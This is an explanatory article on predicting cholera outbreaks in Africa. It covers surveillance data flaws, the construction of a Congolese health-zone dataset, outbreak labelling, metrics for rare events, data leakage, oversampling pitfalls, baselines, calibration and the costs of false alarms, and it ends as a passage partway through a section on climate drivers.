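# Predicting cholera outbreaks in Africa from social, environmental and climate data

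## Cholera in Africa and the records used to predict it

Cholera is an acute diarrhoeal disease caught by swallowing the bacterium *Vibrio cholerae*, usually in water or food contaminated with faeces. It persists where safe water and toilets are scarce, and most deaths from it now occur in Africa. Researchers have tried to forecast outbreaks there from past case counts and from data on rainfall, temperature, drought, poverty, and water, sanitation and hygiene (WASH). They hope health ministries and aid agencies will use the forecasts to move supplies, vaccines and money before an outbreak grows. This is difficult partly because the disease leaves little time to respond, and partly because the case records have serious faults.

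### The disease and what a warning allows

The bacteria leave a patient's body in the stool. If sewage reaches a well, river or lake, everyone who drinks from it is at risk, and unwashed hands carry the infection to food and to others in the household. Patients lose water and salts very fast. An untreated patient can die within hours, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Cholera*, and a severe case needs intravenous fluids and antibiotics without delay.

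Cholera treatment is cheap and effective. Worldwide, fewer than 1 in 100 cholera patients in health facilities died in 2025, though 12 countries did worse. These figures come from a WHO release that allAfrica's *WHO Reports Latest Global Trends in Cholera, Meningitis and Plague* (2026) reprints in full. More than one in five reported deaths happened outside a health facility, so many patients still die because treatment is too far away or comes too late.

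With a few weeks' notice of an outbreak, a district could stock rehydration salts and drip fluids, open treatment points close to the people at risk, and try to slow the spread. *A simulation-based policy analysis of anticipatory action for cholera outbreaks*, a modelling study of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, covers chlorination points at communal water sources, hygiene kits with soap and water-purification tablets, new latrines and vaccination. Gavi, the alliance that funds much of the oral vaccine supply, says in *How the DRC is outpacing cholera* that a single dose gives short-term protection and two doses can protect for up to three years.

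Between 2015 and 2023, the average vaccination response came 105 days into an outbreak. In the simulations in *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times*, a response after 15 days averted about 80 per cent of the cases that occurred with a 105-day response. A response after 60 days averted about 40 per cent, and one after 90 days about 25 per cent. These gains come from reacting faster to an outbreak that has already begun, so they do not strictly require a forecast, and a forecast adds to them only if somebody acts on it. 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* covers 52 cholera outbreaks in six countries, assessed against targets of seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete an early response. Health services met the detection target in 90 per cent of the outbreaks but missed the response target in a third of them,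 which gives some reason to doubt that they would act on a forecast.

### The burden in 2025 and 2026

WHO (2026) reports 451,499 cholera cases and 7,870 deaths from 47 countries in 2025, the most deaths in any year since 1999. In 2024, 60 countries reported 560,823 cases and 6,028 deaths, according to *WHO Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) from the Global Task Force on Cholera Control (GTFCC), an international partnership. Reported cases fell by about a fifth, while deaths rose by 30 per cent. Some of the fall in cases may be because fewer countries reported. In WHO's African Region, reported cases rose by 34 per cent and deaths by 58 per cent.

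WHO attributes around 90 per cent of the 2025 cases and deaths to five African countries (Sudan, South Sudan, Nigeria, Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo) together with Yemen and Bangladesh. allAfrica's *Cholera Deaths Soared in 2025, Africa Having 90% of cases* (2026) lists all seven, but its opening sentence attributes the 90 per cent to five African countries alone. The error may come from an older statistic. allAfrica's *Africa CDC Raises Alarm As Cholera Cases More Than Double* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention attributed 87.8 per cent of the year's cases to the same five African countries, but apparently out of an African total of just over 310,000. WHO's figures for its African Region also leave out part of the continent, because WHO counts Sudan and Somalia in its Eastern Mediterranean Region, along with Yemen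 and Afghanistan.

WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) lists 114,829 cholera cases and 1,318 deaths in 23 countries for 2026 up to 31 May. The African Region accounted for 61,888 of those cases and 1,230 of the deaths, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo alone for 28,567 and 815. *Cholera killed more than 3,000 this year* (Ayobami, 2026) reports that the world total had passed 3,000 deaths by the end of September, nearly nine in ten of them in Africa. It also reports WHO's warning that the current El Niño could make the situation worse, since floods and water shortages can both help cholera spread.

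Such totals go out of date quickly. Based on WHO's percentages, Nigeria reported only about 38 cases in the four weeks to 26 April 2026. In May it reported 5,798. By 12 August its total for the year was above 50,000, according to figures from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reported in Global Issues' *Cholera spreads across borders in West and Central Africa* (2026). Forecasters would most like to predict this kind of rise while case numbers are still low, as Nigeria's were in April.

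### Which places, when, and how many

"Predicting cholera" can mean three different tasks, and a model that is good at one may be useless for another.

Some models rank places by their cholera risk over years, which suits slow and lasting measures such as piped water, latrines and preventive vaccination. Ngomba, Esso and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of priority areas for cholera control, Cameroon*, sorted areas by priority for this purpose. According to Gavi, planners in the Democratic Republic of the Congo chose zones for early vaccination after studying ten years of outbreaks and finding that cholera had come back every year in some zones. Planners can do much of this with simple arithmetic on old case counts.

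Other models estimate whether an outbreak will start in a given place within a given period, such as the next four weeks. Their output is a yes or no, or a probability, and can help decide where to send supplies this month. A fixed list of risky places does not show when an outbreak is likely to start.

The remaining task is to forecast how many cases will follow. Hospitals need this number to plan beds, and ministries need it to order drip fluids. A correct warning that an outbreak will start gives little indication of whether 100 or 10,000 people will fall ill. In *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues at Google, several universities and WHO's regional office for Africa forecast the number of dengue cases per month in each Mexican municipality, but only a yes-or-no outcome for cholera in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

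### How cases enter the records

All three tasks use the same kind of record. A clinic counts its patients and reports the count to a district office, which reports to the ministry. The ministry then reports to WHO. GTFCC's *Public health surveillance for cholera* (2024) gives the system's purpose as detecting outbreaks early, responding to them and directing control measures. The records were only later used to train statistical models, and they are poorly suited to that use.

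Most recorded cholera cases are suspected cases, which a clinic diagnosed from symptoms without a laboratory test. To confirm a case, a laboratory has to find the bacterium in a stool sample, which requires equipment and transport and often takes days. WHO's *Multi-country outbreak of cholera* (2026) combines suspected and confirmed cases unless otherwise stated.

The definition of a "suspected" case also varies. To detect a new outbreak, GTFCC (2025) counts only people aged two or older who have acute watery diarrhoea with severe dehydration, or who died of acute watery diarrhoea. The rule is strict because many infections cause watery diarrhoea, especially in small children, and a looser one would set off constant false alarms. Once an outbreak is under way, the definition becomes broader. In the outbreak regions of Cameroon, Ngomba and colleagues included patients older than two with acute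 watery diarrhoea. According to WHO's *Cholera Outbreak Toolbox* (2026), the definition depends on the cholera situation in the area. Part of the jump in numbers at the start of an outbreak can therefore come from the change of definition, and a model trained on the counts alone cannot separate that part from real spread.

Many cholera cases are never recorded, and WHO considers the true burden substantially higher than the reported one. Other cases are reported late, sometimes in batches, which can produce a spike in the data for a week when infections did not rise. WHO revises its figures as reports come in. Testing a forecasting model on the revised figures can be misleading, because they are better than the data any ministry had at the time.

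Some data are also missing. WHO's table for March 2026 has dashes instead of Nigeria's monthly cases, and WHO notes under the table that missing data do not imply the absence of cholera. Two months later, Nigeria had the highest monthly count in the African Region.

Even WHO's own totals can differ widely. Its running count for 2025 reached 614,828 cases and 7,598 deaths in 33 countries by 28 December, according to WHO's *Multi-country outbreak of cholera, epidemiological update #33* (2026). The annual figure has 163,000 fewer cases, yet it covers more countries and includes more deaths. Much of this difference is probably due to what each figure counts. WHO's running counts include acute watery diarrhoea as well as cholera, and Afghanistan, which reports its cases as acute watery diarrhoea, had 43,292 cases but only 18 deaths in the first five months of 2026. Afghanistan is not among the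 seven countries that dominate the annual figure for 2025. Congolese death counts for 2026 also disagree. WHO reported 815 deaths by the end of May, while Global Issues carried UNICEF's figure of nearly 700 in August. Because the later figure is lower, either the two counts cover different things or one of them is incomplete.

National totals are the easiest figures to obtain but the least useful for deciding where to send help. In the four weeks to 29 March 2026, 17 per cent of cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were in Kinshasa, in the far west, and 16 per cent were in Sud-Kivu, on the eastern border. Even provincial figures are too coarse for deciding where to put a treatment centre. WHO's toolbox defines a surveillance unit as the lowest administrative level at which officials decide on control measures, typically the second or third tier. The Democratic Republic of the Congo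 runs its health services and reports weekly cases by health zone, which is about the size of a district. But finer data have smaller counts, which one missing report can distort, and outside researchers need permission under national rules to see the data.

### Building the Congolese panel

Muslim and colleagues describe step by step how they turned such reports into data for a model. They started with the Congolese surveillance system's weekly cholera records from the first week of 2010 to July 2025. They wanted a panel, which is a table with one row for each health zone in each week.

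Each record had a year and a week number, but some had week 53 in years without one. The team first dated those records 28 December and dropped any others that it could not place in a valid week.

Staff had entered the names of health zones as free text, with varying capitals, spaces and punctuation. The team standardised these and applied a dictionary of synonyms, so that "BAGIRA KASHA" became "BAGIRA" and "SHABUNDA CENTRE" became "SHABUNDA", which left 403 zones. A mistake in this step can split one outbreak between two names, each with too few cases to attract notice, or merge two zones into one. The country's official list is longer than 403, and *Planetary Prediction Engine* (2026), which includes forecasts of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, uses 519 health zones. The other 116 may have no entries in the cholera system, in which case they get no forecast, or they may be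 the product of later boundary changes.

Many zones had several records for the same week because offices had resubmitted or corrected their figures. Where the duplicates disagreed, the team kept the number that occurred most often, or the larger one in a tie. This rule is sensible for typing errors but works less well for corrections, because it keeps a wrong figure that an office sent twice over the right figure that it sent once. Some population figures were also wrong, so the team discarded any below 10,000 and filled the gaps using the same zone's figures from other weeks.

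Health zones did not report every week, and the source data did not distinguish weeks without a report from weeks without cholera. In the last and most important step, the team created a row for each of the 403 zones in each of the 811 weeks, 326,833 rows in all, and entered zero wherever there was no record or the record's count was blank.

There may have been no good alternative to counting weeks without records as zeros in this source, but the team could have added a covariate (an input variable that a model uses to make its prediction) to mark those weeks. None of the twelve inputs it derived from the zones' histories does this. The false zeros are unlikely to fall at random. WHO names conflict, displacement and flooding among the conditions that favour cholera, and clinics also stop sending their weekly returns in those conditions. Some of the periods with the fewest recorded cases in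 the panel may therefore come from zones in crisis.

The team classed 15 zones as endemic, meaning that they had at least 156 weeks of surveillance before November 2023 and reported cases in at least half of those weeks. Another 340 zones had cholera occasionally, and 48 had never reported a case.

### When a rise in cases counts as an outbreak

The outbreak label is the rule that turns case records into the yes or no that a model must predict. A panel of weekly counts does not identify outbreaks without such a rule, and two teams that use the same data but different labels are predicting different things.

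Muslim and colleagues define an outbreak's onset as a three-week window with at least 100 suspected cases in total. They test a forecast for a zone only if the zone had fewer than 50 cases in the week the forecast was made, which is meant to exclude outbreaks that are already apparent. The correct answer is yes if such a window begins within the lead time of one, two, four or eight weeks. They credit the rule to a 2026 preprint by Alam and colleagues, *A decision analytic framework for triggering cholera outbreak response*. The title suggests that the threshold serves the practical purpose of deciding when to start a response, rather than identifying when an epidemic begins biologically.

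Suppose a zone's weekly counts are 5, 10, 20, 45, 80, 120 and 110. At a lead of one week, the labels are as follows.

| Week of forecast | Cases that week | Cases in the three weeks that follow | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 75 | No |
| 2 | 10 | 145 | Yes |
| 3 | 20 | 245 | Yes |
| 4 | 45 | 310 | Yes |
| 5 | 80 | not needed | Left out: 50 cases or more |

One outbreak has produced three positive labels. With a lead of eight weeks it would produce ten, if the weeks before it were quiet, because every forecast made in the eight weeks before a qualifying window is labelled positive. The stated lead time is also imprecise. The week 2 label is positive at "one week ahead", but the running total does not pass 100 until week 5.

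False zeros can hide a real emergence or create a false one. If the zone sends no report in week 4, the panel shows 0 instead of 45, and the total for weeks 3 to 5 drops from 145 to 100. That is just enough to keep the label for week 2, and one fewer case would have removed it. If the report for week 6 is missing instead, the zone looks quiet in the middle of its epidemic and becomes eligible again. Because week 7 alone has 110 cases, the panel then shows a second emergence that never took place.

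The rule, as the paper states it, also works poorly in zones where cholera is always present. A zone with a steady 40 cases a week stays eligible because it is below 50, and any three weeks add up to 120, so the answer is yes every week even though nothing has emerged. In such zones, a model can score well by predicting that next month will resemble this one, which is much easier than predicting an outbreak in a place that has been free of the disease. The rule also does not adjust for population, so larger zones will reach the threshold more often, although a hundred cases are far more serious in a small rural zone than in a crowded part of Kinshasa.

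The lead time alone changes how rare the event is. In the test period, November 2023 to July 2025, the base rate (the share of all eligible zones and weeks with a yes) was 0.92 per cent at one week ahead (323 positives) and 2.40 per cent at eight weeks (776 positives). The paper calls these positives "events", but each is one week in one zone, so there must have been fewer separate outbreaks. Across the different groups of zones and lead times, the base rate ranged from 0.69 to 23.4 per cent.

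## How the accuracy of an outbreak prediction is measured

Researchers test a prediction model on places and dates where they already know whether an outbreak occurred. The most familiar measure of its performance is accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right. Because cholera outbreaks are rare, a model that never predicts one can still be 99 per cent accurate. Other measures are more informative, but each is incomplete, and all of them can be too high if the model's training data contains information about the test outcomes.

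### Right and wrong warnings

For predictions one week ahead, 323 of the about 35,109 eligible zone-weeks in the Congolese test data were positive, or 0.92 per cent. A model that never predicts an outbreak would get only those 323 wrong, so its accuracy would be 99.1 per cent.

A model that flags 80 per cent of the positives and gives no warning for 95 per cent of the negatives produces 258 correct warnings (true positives, TP) and 65 misses (false negatives, FN). It also produces 1,739 false alarms (false positives, FP) and correctly gives no warning in 33,047 cases (true negatives, TN). The usual measures of accuracy are ratios of these four counts.

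| Measure | Formula | Model that never warns | Model that warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 95% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 12.9% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.22 |

The model that never warns has an accuracy four percentage points higher. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), a survey of errors in research that uses machine learning, lists accuracy as a poor choice of measure for such imbalanced data.

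Only about 13 per cent of the other model's warnings are right, because it correctly flags 80 per cent of the 323 positive zone-weeks (about 258) but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 34,786 quiet ones (about 1,739). It may still be the useful model. A zone-week with a warning has a 12.9 per cent chance of being positive, 14 times the 0.92 per cent chance for a zone-week picked at random. Over the 88 weeks of testing, the model gives about 23 warnings a week. A ministry that checked those 23 zones each week, instead of all of the roughly 399 eligible zones, would cover four-fifths of the positives.

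The other ratios can also mislead on their own. Sensitivity is 100 per cent for a model that warns everywhere every week, and specificity is 100 per cent for one that never warns. Precision can be 100 per cent for a model with one correct warning and 322 misses. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity, but it gives misses and false alarms equal weight. One outbreak can also produce several positive zone-weeks, so a model that flags every week before the large, slow outbreaks could have high sensitivity while missing many of the sudden ones.

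Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, precision equals

sensitivity × *b* / [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)].

Precision is hard to interpret without the base rate, because it rises with the base rate even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. At 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, precision is 13 per cent when the base rate is 0.92 per cent, 28 per cent when it is 2.4 per cent, and 83 per cent when it is 23.4 per cent. All three base rates occur in the Congolese data.

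### Scores for a ranked list

Most models give each zone a score, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a warning. A lower threshold catches more outbreaks but raises more false alarms. AUC and PR-AUC summarise a model's performance over all possible thresholds.

Suppose a model ranks ten zones by risk, and outbreaks follow in the zones it ranked second and fourth. Pairing each of the two outbreak zones with each of the eight quiet ones gives 16 pairs. The outbreak zone ranks higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. To calculate PR-AUC, researchers commonly average the precision at each outbreak zone's rank. Precision is 1/2 at second place and 2/4 at fourth place, so the PR-AUC is 0.50.

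Adding 90 zones where cholera never occurs, which any model would rank last, raises the AUC to 193/196, or 0.98, even though the model has not improved. The PR-AUC stays at 0.50. The 48 Congolese zones with no recorded cholera had the same effect, since none of them had an outbreak in the test period. Muslim and colleagues chose PR-AUC over AUC because outbreaks were rare.

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 but a PR-AUC equal to the base rate. At a base rate of 0.92 per cent, a PR-AUC of 0.3 is therefore more than 30 times the result of guessing, even though it looks poor next to an AUC of 0.9.

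A model with a good AUC can still give unreliable warnings, as a study of rainfall shows. *RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used records from 35 weather stations in Bangladesh to predict heavy rain on the following day, which occurred on 4 per cent of test days. The model had an AUC of 0.866. But even with the threshold that worked best on the test data, only 27 per cent of its warnings were correct, and it predicted 37 per cent of the days with heavy rain.

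Precision@5 is closer to how a response team works. Each week, the researcher takes the five zones with the highest scores, counts how many then had an outbreak and divides by five. The reported figure is the average over all weeks. It doesn't count outbreaks in lower-ranked zones, and it gives an outbreak of 100 cases the same weight as one of 10,000.

The highest possible Precision@5 also changes with the lead time. At one week ahead, the Congolese data average 3.7 positives per week, so even a perfect list could not average more than 0.73. At eight weeks ahead, the average is 9.6 positives, and a perfect list could come much closer to 1. A model's higher Precision@5 at eight weeks than at one therefore does not mean that distant outbreaks are easier to predict.

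### Errors in the number of cases

Forecasts of case numbers need measures of distance. To calculate RMSE, researchers square each error, average the squares and take the root:

RMSE = √[ Σ(forecast − actual)² / *n* ].

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the errors, ignoring their sign. If a model is wrong by 50 cases in each of five districts, its MAE and its root mean squared error (RMSE) are both 50. If another model is wrong by 10 cases in each of four districts and by 200 in the fifth, its MAE is 48 but its RMSE is 90. Neither measure shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low, which matters because a shortage of drip fluids is worse than a surplus.

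A few large places can dominate the RMSE, as Muslim and colleagues point out for their estimates of heart-disease deaths in American counties. In one of their tests, adding covariates reduced the MAE by 29 per cent and the RMSE by 79 per cent. The RMSE alone would make the improvement in a typical county look much larger than it was.

Models that minimise squared errors also tend to forecast values near the average, because a forecast far from the average produces a very large squared error if it is wrong. When Alve and colleagues used forecast rainfall amounts to warn of heavy rain, they caught only 11 per cent of the days with heavy rain. A model of cholera cases could likewise have a low RMSE but rarely forecast a large epidemic.

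A single number also doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is, so many epidemic forecasters publish ranges. They commonly score these with the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasting from wastewater, calls the field's de facto standard. Each range is scored by adding its width to a penalty for any outcome outside it, and lower is better. For an 80 per cent range, the penalty is ten points for each case above or below the range. If the range is 50 to 200 cases and 230 people fall ill, the score is 150 + 300 = 450. A range of 20 to 260 would have scored 240, so the method discourages ranges narrower than the evidence supports. The weighted interval score combines the scores for several such ranges with the error of the central forecast.

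### Random rows, whole districts or later dates

All these scores depend on which part of the data the researchers keep back for the test.

| Data kept back | Question the test answers |
|---|---|
| Random zone-weeks | Can the model fill gaps in the records of places and periods that it was trained on? |
| Whole districts | Does it work in places that supplied no training data? |
| Later dates | Does it forecast the future in places with a known history? |
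| Later dates in other districts | Does it forecast the future in new places? |

A ministry that wants forecasts for its own health zones needs to test the model on dates later than those it was trained on (a temporal holdout). This test gives little indication of how well the model would work in a neighbouring country. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) examined records of hard drives, loans, online learners and hospital stays, and found that 52 to 95 per cent of these units had rows in both the training and test data when the data were split by date.

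Random splits are common and are often the easiest test for a model, because they allow leakage. Suppose a health zone has positive labels from week 10 to week 14, and a random split puts week 12 in the test set and the other weeks in the training set. A model given only the zone's name and the week number can get week 12 right, because the training rows for weeks 11 and 13 have the same name, almost the same week number and a positive label. In a real forecast of week 12, the label for week 13 would not be available yet. The three-week outbreak label makes the leakage worse, because the labels for weeks 11 and 12 share two of their three weekly counts.

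Information can also leak between neighbouring districts. Suppose a flood in week 12 brings cholera to two districts on the same river, and the split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set. The model can then learn that this date and amount of rain went with an outbreak, and apply that to the test district. Holding out all of the test district's data does not prevent this if its neighbour stays in the training set. *The overlapping global distribution of dengue, chikungunya, Zika and yellow fever* therefore held out blocks of land measuring 500 by 500 kilometres when testing its maps of these diseases.

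Alve and colleagues measured the effect of this leak on predictions of whether it would rain the next day. They trained a random forest using only the station and the date. On random rows it had an AUC of 0.889, higher than any of their models achieved on future years, even those that used recent rainfall. On future years its AUC fell to 0.835, below the 0.859 they got from each station's long-term average for the time of year. The AUC of a random forest that used recent rainfall fell only from 0.883 to 0.879, so the leak was much larger for the model that used only the station and date.

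Inputs that stay fixed over time can identify a place almost as well as its name. *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026) suggests that a model can use such inputs to identify the county a row of data came from. Figures for poverty or access to piped water could identify a health zone in the same way if they never change from week to week.

In other fields, the effect of random splits on measured accuracy varies. *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* reports that the share of variation explained by a model of blood glucose fell from 94 per cent with random splits to 69 per cent when the model was tested on later dates. *Drone-based geospatial prediction modeling identifies Fasciola hepatica infection risk*, a study of liver fluke in Peruvian sheep, found that keeping training and test areas separate cut a random forest's accuracy from 0.88 to 0.62,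 although its sensitivity rose from 0.61 to 0.98. But Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that ignoring the order of dates inflated AUC by only 0.023 on average in data sets with genuine dates. The error from a random split may therefore be small, but outsiders cannot tell its size until someone tests the model on later dates.

Data can be split by date once or repeatedly. For dengue in the Mekong Delta, *A district-level ensemble model to enhance dengue prediction and control* trained models on data up to a given month, tested them on the next three months, then added a month to the training data and repeated the process. The researchers kept the data from 2017 to 2022 for a final test.

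The training data must also stop early enough that no label includes cases from after the cut-off date. Muslim and colleagues left out one week of data before their cut-off of 1 November 2023 for each week of lead time. Because the label adds up three weeks of cases, their stated rule still seems to allow an overlap of up to two weeks, which is too little to matter in almost 14 years of training data.

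Leakage can also come from the researchers' own choices. If they try ten versions of a model and report the one that did best on the test set, part of its lead is luck. Roth tried this on 2,047 data sets and found that it raised the AUC by 0.040 on average and inflated it in 92 per cent of cases. Researchers usually avoid this by using a separate validation set to choose between versions. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) reserves the final test set for the reported score and does not allow it to be used to select inputs, settings or thresholds.

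Some inputs are results of the outcome a model is meant to predict, which is a form of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure from the use of drugs for high blood pressure. A cholera model would have the same fault if it used deliveries of rehydration salts that followed the first reports of an outbreak. Kapoor and Narayanan's original survey found errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields, with leakage in every field. Roth reports that their updated list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

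### Copying outbreaks before or after the split

Because outbreaks are rare, a model can make few errors in training by always predicting that none will occur. To counter this, researchers often oversample, which means adding copies of the outbreak records, or artificial records that resemble them, until outbreaks make up a larger share of the data. This is legitimate within the training set, but doing it before the data are split into training and test sets can make the test invalid, because copies of the same record can end up in both.

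If a dataset has ten outbreak records and each is copied until there are ten of it, the dataset has 100 outbreak rows. Suppose 70 per cent of all rows are then randomly assigned to training and 30 per cent to the test. Each outbreak row in the test has nine duplicates, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. A model that only memorises its training rows will therefore flag almost every outbreak in the test.

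If the researcher splits the data before copying records, seven of the ten records go to training and are copied into 70 rows. The other three stay in the test set unchanged. None of them has a duplicate in training, so memorising the training rows no longer helps the model predict the test records.

A popular variant, SMOTE, makes artificial records instead of exact copies. It takes a real outbreak record, finds similar outbreak records and places a new one on the line between two of them. If researchers do this before splitting the data, as in Campbell, Racault and colleagues' *Cholera Risk* (2020), the training data can include an artificial record that was made from a test record and is very similar to it. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) describes how this mistake inflated scores in research on premature birth. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026),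 more than 20 studies in that field had near-perfect results that fell sharply when researchers split the data first. That survey also checked 71 papers that proposed new versions of SMOTE. In 34, the researchers stated that they had oversampled only the training data, and in 36 they did not say.

Oversampling before the split also raises the base rate of outbreaks in the test set, which raises precision even if no record leaks. Suppose researchers add outbreaks until there is one for every ten quiet zone-weeks. The model with 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity would then have a precision of 62 per cent instead of 13 per cent.

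Leaked copies probably inflate AUC most in small data sets. Roth reports that oversampling inflated it by 0.247 with 50 rows and by 0.069 with 2,000. These figures warrant some caution because Roth describes the copying in one place as happening before the data were split and in another as happening within one side of the split.

Researchers can avoid copying outbreaks by giving each one more weight in training. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of predictions about which telephone customers would leave, tested SMOTE and weighting with the same faulty order of steps and found inflated scores only with SMOTE.

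### Better than last week or last year

A forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than the simple estimates a ministry could make without it. The ministry could assume that next week will be the same as this week, or use the average for the same week in past years. Both are strong baselines for cholera because an outbreak usually lasts several weeks and the disease often returns to the same places.

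Researchers express the improvement as skill:

skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error).

If a zone has weekly counts of 5, 10, 20, 45, 80, 120 and 110, repeating the previous week's count gives an RMSE of 24.7 over the last six weeks. Compared with that baseline, a model with an RMSE of 20 has a skill of 0.19. An RMSE of 30 gives a skill of −0.21, which means the model is less accurate than repeating the previous week's count.

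A model can score highly and still barely improve on a simple baseline. Alve and colleagues found that long-term averages alone separated wet from drier months with 88.4 per cent accuracy, and that none of their models improved on this by more than 0.8 percentage points in future years. For rain on the next day, their standard model with recent rainfall had a skill of 0.074 over the seasonal average, but this advantage disappeared at longer lead times. Repeating the previous day's weather was a much weaker baseline, with an AUC of 0.763 against 0.859 for the seasonal average. Comparing a model with only one baseline, especially the weaker one, can therefore make the model look better than it is.

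Prediction markets have forecast infectious diseases less accurately than simple baselines, even though market prices could reflect newer data (*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, 2026). *EpiCastBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for epidemic forecasts, includes simple methods because they can remain competitive with complex ones. Studies of civil war, another rare event, had claimed large gains from complex models. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage in those studies, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

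A forecast of "same as last week" never predicts a rise from a quiet start. Because most weeks are quiet, it can beat other forecasts on average and still fail every time a warning would help. Forecasters should therefore also report results for the weeks in which an outbreak began. The Congolese test partly does this by leaving out zones that already have 50 or more cases.

Muslim and colleagues compare their model with a stronger baseline than either simple method. Their baseline is the same type of model with twelve inputs from past cases, population and season. The comparison shows what their additional data contribute, but not whether their model also beats a list of zones ranked by last week's cases.

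### Whether a 20 per cent risk means 20 per cent

A model is calibrated if outbreaks follow about a fifth of its predictions of a 20 per cent risk, about half of its predictions of a 50 per cent risk, and so on. AUC, PR-AUC and Precision@5 do not measure calibration. Halving every probability would not change the ranking of the zones, so all three scores would stay the same. Anyone weighing the cost of a response against the risk of an outbreak needs calibrated probabilities.

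The Brier score measures how far the forecast probabilities are from what happened. It is the average of (*p* − outcome)², where *p* is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 for an outbreak and 0 for none, so lower is better. But when outbreaks are rare, even a bad forecast can have a low score. A forecast of zero risk everywhere would score 0.0092 on the Congolese data. Researchers therefore need to compare the Brier score with a baseline too.

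A model can rank places fairly well even when its probabilities are poor, as the dengue model for Thailand in *Machine learning reveals temperature as a key predictor of dengue risk* shows. Its AUC was 0.94 on the training years, 0.80 in 2017–2019 and 0.74 in 2020–2022, during and after the main disruption from COVID-19. Over the same periods, its Brier score rose from 0.116 to 0.198 and then 0.282. In the last period, the model still ranked provinces much better than chance, but its probabilities were less accurate than a forecast of 50 per cent for every province, which would have scored 0.25.

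Giving extra weight to outbreaks can have the same effect. In their cholera model, Muslim and colleagues weighted positive examples by the ratio of negatives to positives. With such a weight, a zone of average risk gets a score near 50 per cent instead of near 1 per cent. The team evaluated the model's ranking, which the weighting need not harm, but the scores need correcting before anyone reads them as probabilities. For this reason, the team used no weights in their model of postpartum depression. Oversampling distorts probabilities in a similar way, even when researchers do it correctly within the training set, and *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* lists poor calibration among the documented harms of oversampling.

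For forecasts of case numbers, the equivalent check is how often the true figure falls within the published range. If 80 per cent ranges contain only 60 per cent of the outcomes, the forecasts are overconfident. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) reports this frequency separately from the size of the errors and the combined interval score. No score suits every purpose, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that sound scoring methods can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

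### The cost of misses and false alarms

Whether 13 per cent precision is good enough depends on how people respond to a warning. Let *B* be the net benefit of responding to a correct warning and *C* the net loss from responding to a false one. The model with 258 correct warnings and 1,739 false ones is better than never warning if 258*B* is greater than 1,739*C*, so *B* must be more than about 6.7 times *C*.

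The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How anticipatory action in the DRC is saving lives from cholera* describes a release of 750,000 dollars in emergency money for five health zones in the Congolese province of Tanganyika, or 150,000 dollars per zone. At that rate, responding to 1,997 warnings would cost about 300 million dollars over 88 weeks. A correct warning would have to bring a net benefit of about one million dollars to justify the false alarms. In practice the sums would be smaller, since several warnings can concern the same outbreak and a repaired well is useful even if no outbreak comes. Still, no fund could spend this much on each of 23 warnings a week. A fund would need a higher warning threshold, which would mean fewer false alarms but more missed outbreaks.

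If a warning only prompts a phone call to the zone's health office to ask about missing reports and check the stock of rehydration salts, seven or eight calls for each correct warning would cost little. A ministry could use a low threshold for making calls and a much higher one for spending money.

The choice of threshold can reverse the apparent effect of a better model. Muslim and colleagues added geographical data to a model that screens American mothers for postpartum depression. When they flagged the fifth of mothers at highest risk, the new version found an estimated 5,640 more rural cases a year than the old one, but raised 23,474 more false alarms among rural mothers. When they instead set the threshold to catch 80 per cent of cases, adding the same data led to 17,723 fewer rural false alarms but 1,722 more missed rural cases.

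## Drought, rainfall, poverty and water in regression models

Researchers take most of the inputs for cholera models from a short list of suspected causes: drought, heavy rain, heat, poverty, and unsafe water and sanitation. They use regression models to estimate how closely each was associated with cholera in past records. Their findings are mostly consistent for poverty and water but conflict for rain, and few studies tested whether the results could forecast an outbreak.

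### How weather and poverty lead to cholera

Weather affects cholera mainly through drinking water. Heavy rain can make sewers and latrines overflow into clean water. In dry areas, drought can empty shallow wells and rainwater tanks, so people turn to unsafe sources. Warm seas help the bacterium grow and survive in coastal water, and it can then reach people through water supplies or seafood. *How El Niño forecasts can help prevent cholera deaths in Africa*, an article in The Conversation by a research team that studied El Niño, describes these three pathways. El Niño is a warming of the equatorial Pacific every few years that changes rainfall around the world.

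Drought dries up wells, and Charnley, Kelman and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Exploring relationships between drought and epidemic cholera in Africa* that it also concentrates cholera bacteria in the remaining water and leads people to take risks such as reusing water. Long droughts also cause hunger and displacement, as Cholera Alliance's *Drought-related cholera outbreaks in Africa and the implications for climate change* points out.

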